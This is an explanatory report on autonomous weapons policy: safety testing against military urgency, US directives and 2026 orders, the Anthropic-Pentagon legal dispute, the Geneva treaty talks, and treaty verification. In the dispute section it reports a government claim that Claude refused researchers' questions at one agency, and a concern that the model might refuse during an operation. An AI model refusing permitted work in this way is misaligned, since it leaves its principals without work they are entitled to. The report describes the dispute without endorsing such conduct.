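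Urgency affects how much testing makes sense. Suppose an army under attack can use a new drone now or test it for a month, and 20 soldiers would die because of the delay. There is a 10% chance that the drone has a fault that would kill 500 civilians and friendly soldiers before anyone corrected it, and the test would find this fault 80% of the time. Testing would save 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = 40 lives on average, twice as many as would be lost through the delay. If the delay would lead to 60 deaths instead, a shorter test or a limited deployment would probably be better. The army can make this comparison without knowing whether it will win the war. As with restraint, a commander cannot lawfully decide by this calculation alone.

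Regan and Davidovic add a duty to avoid a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less secure and lead them to arm. AI weapons are especially likely to cause this because outsiders cannot see their software, which may also change quickly. Frightened rivals may deploy their own weapons without testing them properly. Regan and Davidovic recommend that governments avoid talk of an "arms race" or of overwhelming advantage, publish their weapons-testing procedures without revealing technical details, and agree to keep autonomous weapons out of some areas. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, by contrast, repeatedly describes military AI as a race for dominance.

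The race models support some kinds of openness more than others. A state that publishes its testing process shows rivals that it is taking care without revealing how close they are to it in capability, so publishing is unlikely to set off a race between near equals. Sharing technical safety knowledge is riskier, because it may help an adversary field a weapon it would otherwise consider too dangerous. Promises are also easy to reverse. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and by 2026 it was listing testing among the areas with "blockers".

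### The cost of defeat

Losing a war can be as bad as the argument from victory assumes. Hammes points to the murders, rapes and kidnappings that Russian forces have committed in Ukraine. A conquered state cannot stop such crimes or put anyone on trial for them. But many defeats are much less complete. The United States lost its war in Afghanistan in 2021, yet it still has its government, its courts and the most powerful armed forces in the world, and it can still set standards for its own weapons.

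People who make this argument also tend to confuse a weapon's success with a country's survival. If a safety rule makes a drone hold fire in five more missions out of 100, the army may need to buy more drones or use artillery instead, but it rarely loses the war as a result. Anyone who claims that a particular safety measure would lead to national defeat has to explain how, and the explanation will differ between an interceptor that protects a capital and a munition that searches for lorries.

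Some limits apply even if breaking them would prevent defeat. The legal bans on attacking civilians or surrendered soldiers make no exception for the losing side, so a weapon designed to ignore surrender would be unlawful no matter how badly the war was going. The philosopher Michael Walzer, however, argued that a "supreme emergency" might justify breaking even the rule against attacking civilians, and gave Britain's situation early in the Second World War as an example. His exception covers only an imminent and extraordinary threat, such as a Nazi conquest, so it would not justify designing weapons in peacetime without safety features in case such an emergency arose.

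### Waiting to be sure of success

No weapon makes victory certain. Stafford and colleagues list several reasons why a new one may fail, including a design flaw, an effective defence, poor military strategy and an enemy more determined than expected. Even if the weapon succeeds, the state that built it may not keep its lead. If a rival has a 30% chance of overtaking the leader each year, the leader has a 17% chance of staying ahead for five years. A state that waits until it is sure of winning before it addresses safety will therefore delay indefinitely.

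If "sure" only means "likely enough", as defenders of the argument could say, a state would still have to decide what chance of success is enough and how much of that chance it would give up to prevent an accident. This is the ordinary trade-off between safety and victory, which designers face from the start. Faults also cost more to correct if the decision is put off until after delivery.

A state that gains an advantage may not become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who noted that the atomic bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Fear of a German bomb had been a main reason for hurrying.

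The weaker claim that being ahead makes safety easier to pursue has better support. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, more capable states choose more safety when each state knows only its own capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar pattern for two AI companies. The company in front races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either that research or its rival catches up. The company behind always races. A state leading a weapons race by six months could likewise spend four of them on testing and still field its weapon first. It would do this testing during the race, while its rival could still overtake it.

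## How states have set the balance in policy and treaties

Governments rarely rank victory, security, safety and cost openly, but readers can infer a ranking from their rules. If a government lets officials skip a review in an emergency, it values speed more than the extra check. A state that gives up a useful weapon by treaty accepts a somewhat lower chance of victory to protect people.

### What the American directive requires

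American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets conditions for developing and fielding them but does not ban them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises these conditions.

The best-known condition is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the kind of fighting. The condition does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people, including some senior officers, have read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the policy never uses the phrase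 "human in the loop".

A commander can meet the condition by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that every radar in it belongs to the enemy, and launches a drone to search it for an hour. The commander has exercised judgment, although nobody approves the drone's choice of radar. This is approval in advance, and its soundness depends on the commander's information.

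The tests that the directive requires must also show that a weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for instructions. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon can only stop. On this point the directive puts safety above victory, because the weapon must abandon its mission rather than attack outside the commander's limits.

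Finally, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", which puts victory first in those cases. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver and, every year until 2029, the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

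Some weapons are exempt, including cyber weapons and mines. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 edition an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

Written rules may also have little effect on the engineers. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO audit of ten of the military's more than 300 AI projects. The auditors asked about separate 2021 guidelines, which call for testing and monitoring but are not binding. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across all 300, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten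 authorised posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### Doctrine, memorandum and command in 2026

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI starting actions while people monitor, but it is more cautious than its most quoted lines suggest. According to NDTV, it warns against relying too much on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions, but doesn't provide any. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply describes current practice, so it can be consistent with the disputed passage about the future. The doctrine doesn't authorise any particular weapon, and each one must still pass the directive's reviews.

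The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

The memorandum gives few indications of what the new edition will contain and doesn't specify whether to keep the requirement for human judgment. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Agencies must test military AI rigorously and also remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but the memorandum doesn't explain how to decide whether a test is such a barrier.

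A narrower order on defences against drones is clearer. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that since September 2026 commanders have had to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which gives officials a reason to approve it. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. These rules are reasonable for defensive weapons, because soldiers are exposed to attack while they wait for them. Safety depends partly on whether officials treat a software update as a material change, since an update can introduce faults that the first review could not have found.

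Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the largest change on 30 September, when he said the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) quotes him as explaining that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and deliver combat power "while winning the cost exchange". The mission statement covers victory and cost but doesn't mention safety, though it is only one sentence long and the command's weapons will still need the usual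 reviews.

Sources disagree on whether the command needs a new law. Vincent writes that it does, while The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law and then notify Congress. The second account, which is more detailed, adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

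Congress may also write the directive's main rules into law, so that the Pentagon could not change them alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would keep the human judgment requirement and the reviews, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Human operators would also have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and to intervene or stop them. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out drones that search for targets without a radio link, the type that best resists jamming.

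The committee supported autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigned the independent test office to check them, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. The House version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

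A supplier can also try to set limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked the companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow the use of its Claude model for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

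Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. It said they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were too unreliable to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. It offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, and said the Pentagon had not accepted. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about who could decide whether to do so in future.

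The government feared instead that Claude might not work when it was needed. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the Pentagon's concern that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Choosing a targeting threshold involves the same tension between Anthropic's worry that a weapon would attack the wrong target and the Pentagon's worry that it would fail to act when ordered.

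The June memorandum also addresses security, requiring that no company or adversary be able to disable military AI or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A government has good reason to want this, because an enemy could steal a supplier's off switch. But a contract that forbids a use does not by itself give the supplier such a switch, and a company can decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe without being able to interfere with the product afterwards.

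In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California rejected the first designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

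On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that the second law does not require hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. It also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge thought that the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

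The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from its contracts for now, while the California ruling blocks the other designation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

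The courts have not decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. The second ruling required only that the Pentagon's view of the risk be reasonable. In practice, the Pentagon still decides when such a model is safe enough for a weapon, under a directive it is rewriting.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

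In 2025 a group of government experts worked on drafts that would forbid weapons nobody could use lawfully and require limits on the rest, for example on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack. In 2026 the group agreed on elements for an instrument, including a definition much like the American one. The treaty's members met in Geneva that November and gave negotiators a mandate to draw up an instrument by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

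States disagree most about whether autonomous weapons need a new binding treaty. Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is enough, and has opposed such a treaty. In December 2024, it was one of three states that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 voted for it.

The United States does not support a ban either. It argued in 2018 that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. It has preferred a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI, which it issued in 2023 and which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government gives up little militarily by endorsing a voluntary declaration, but a later government can ignore it without notice.

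About 30 countries want a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and more than 120 favour a binding treaty of some kind. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed a partial ban, covering autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and all those that target people. The proposal would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time, and under supervision that lets a person step in.

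Under these rules a navy could keep an automatic gun that shoots down missiles at sea, but an army could not send a drone to search a busy city for lorries, however accurate its sensors were. States would therefore give up very little defence against fast attacks, where waiting for human approval does the most harm, but considerably more of their ability to attack. The rules would also prohibit an autonomous weapon that targets soldiers, even if it made fewer mistakes than human soldiers do, because the Red Cross objects to leaving a decision about a person's life to a machine.

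### China and Ukraine

China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to count as unacceptable, one with a working off switch is acceptable. Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban in these terms would require China to give up almost nothing. In 2026 China, like the United States, declined to join a declaration on military AI that other governments had signed.

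Ukraine's practice is better documented than its formal policy. How it ranks the four aims seems to depend on how much time there is, since people check ground targets but not each interception of an incoming drone. Ukraine has kept some of these checks even though it cannot be sure of winning. This is evidence against the claim that only a secure state can keep them, although some of the checks also save scarce ammunition.

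### The ban on blinding lasers

Two older treaties provide better evidence of whether states keep limits when they feel threatened. The first is a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. States adopted it before any army had used such weapons widely, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale and the United States was developing another. The United States cancelled its weapon at about the same time.

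The ban on blinding lasers has largely held for three decades without any system of inspections. No army is known to have issued the weapons to its troops on a large scale. This is partly because people were horrified by the idea of deliberately blinding someone, and partly because governments wanted to protect their own soldiers' eyes.

But states also kept nearly all the military value of lasers under the ban. An army that can shoot an enemy soldier gains little from being able to blind one, and the protocol still allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even though some of these can damage eyes by accident. The case shows that rivals can accept a limit without any assurance of victory, but not that they would accept one that required them to give up much military value.

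### The landmine ban and Russia's neighbours

The 1997 Ottawa Convention requires more of its members. They may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which are cheap and which many armies considered useful. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Russia was not bound by the ban and had used mines heavily in Ukraine. A minefield is also a cheap way for a small army with a long border to slow an invader until reinforcements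 arrive.

The ban's defenders reply that anti-personnel mines mostly hurt the people they are supposed to protect. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, counted 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of those whose status was known. The defenders add that the treaty was meant for wartime, so a state that leaves when war seems likely removes its protection just when people may need it.

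Opponents of withdrawal also point out that the convention still allows mines against vehicles, which do more to stop an armoured attack. Supporters answer that soldiers can clear those mines quickly if no anti-personnel mines protect them. Much of the military case depends on how much more delay anti-personnel mines add than artillery or drones covering the same ground. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the treaty. Its land border is much shorter than Finland's and lies in the far north, so its choice doesn't prove that Finland could safely have done the same.

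Ukraine, which had also joined the convention, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, more than three years into the full-scale Russian invasion. The convention has no provision for suspension, and if a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war ends. The drafters had foreseen that a state in danger would want to leave, but the rule did not make Ukraine keep to the ban.

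These departures support part of the argument that safety depends on winning. States abandon a limit when a hostile neighbour doesn't share it and they think it would weaken their defence. In the race models, too, it is harder for one side to stay careful when its rival takes no care.

However, Finland's history fits poorly with the idea that a state accepts limits only once it is sure of success. It joined the landmine ban in 2012, when it had no military alliance to rely on. It joined NATO in 2023, which greatly improved its prospects in a war with Russia, and left the ban afterwards. The other four were already in NATO when they left, but they had come to think that an attack was more likely and that mines would be more useful against it.

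The five states still accept some limits on mines. They remain parties to the amended mines protocol, which sets rules on self-destruction and on fencing and marking minefields. Those rules make mines more expensive and harder to use, but states can still use them.

Most autonomous weapons resemble landmines more than blinding lasers, because they are cheap, useful to a smaller army and already in use. Some members would therefore be likely to leave a complete ban when they felt threatened. Limits on area, duration and type of target have a better chance of lasting, especially if the weapons still work against an invading army. A ban on weapons that target people is less likely to last than those limits but more likely to last than a complete ban. It would still let an army use autonomous weapons against vehicles, radars and aircraft, but not against soldiers on foot, who are the targets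 in much of the fighting in Ukraine.

### Why limits on software are hard to verify

States are also more willing to accept a limit if they can check that their rivals observe it. Nuclear arms treaties limit missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count and satellites can often detect. Autonomy is harder to check because it depends mostly on software. Two drones may look identical and carry the same camera and processor, even though one waits for a person to mark a target and the other chooses its own.

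Suppose a treaty lets inspectors examine the software on a state's 10,000 drones, and 1% of them break the rules. Inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Checking that many is practical, but the results apply only until the software changes. If a technician can load a new program in two minutes, 50 technicians can change all 10,000 drones in less than seven hours after the inspectors leave.

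Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program and later check that each drone still runs it. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, so the later checks don't require reading the code. Somebody still has to examine the original program, but reading a learned targeting program doesn't reliably reveal what it will attack. Inspectors also need to be sure that the fingerprint a drone reports comes from the program it is actually running.

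Safety and security conflict here as well, because a rival's inspectors could use what they learn from the code to deceive the weapon. A neutral inspection body would reduce this danger but become a valuable target for spies.

Battlefield evidence is also hard to interpret, because a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann have proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack, including the human decision behind it, and publish a digital fingerprint of the record at the time. A state later accused by another could open the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it. This could expose a record falsified after the attack, but not an operator who approved every target without looking.

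Negotiators may have more success with features that inspectors can observe from outside. Inspectors can measure a drone's fuel tank or battery and estimate how long it could search. Regan and Davidovic recommend agreed weapon-free areas, which would also help because finding an autonomous weapon in one would be evidence of a violation. These measures don't check the targeting program, but they limit the area and time in which a weapon could go wrong.
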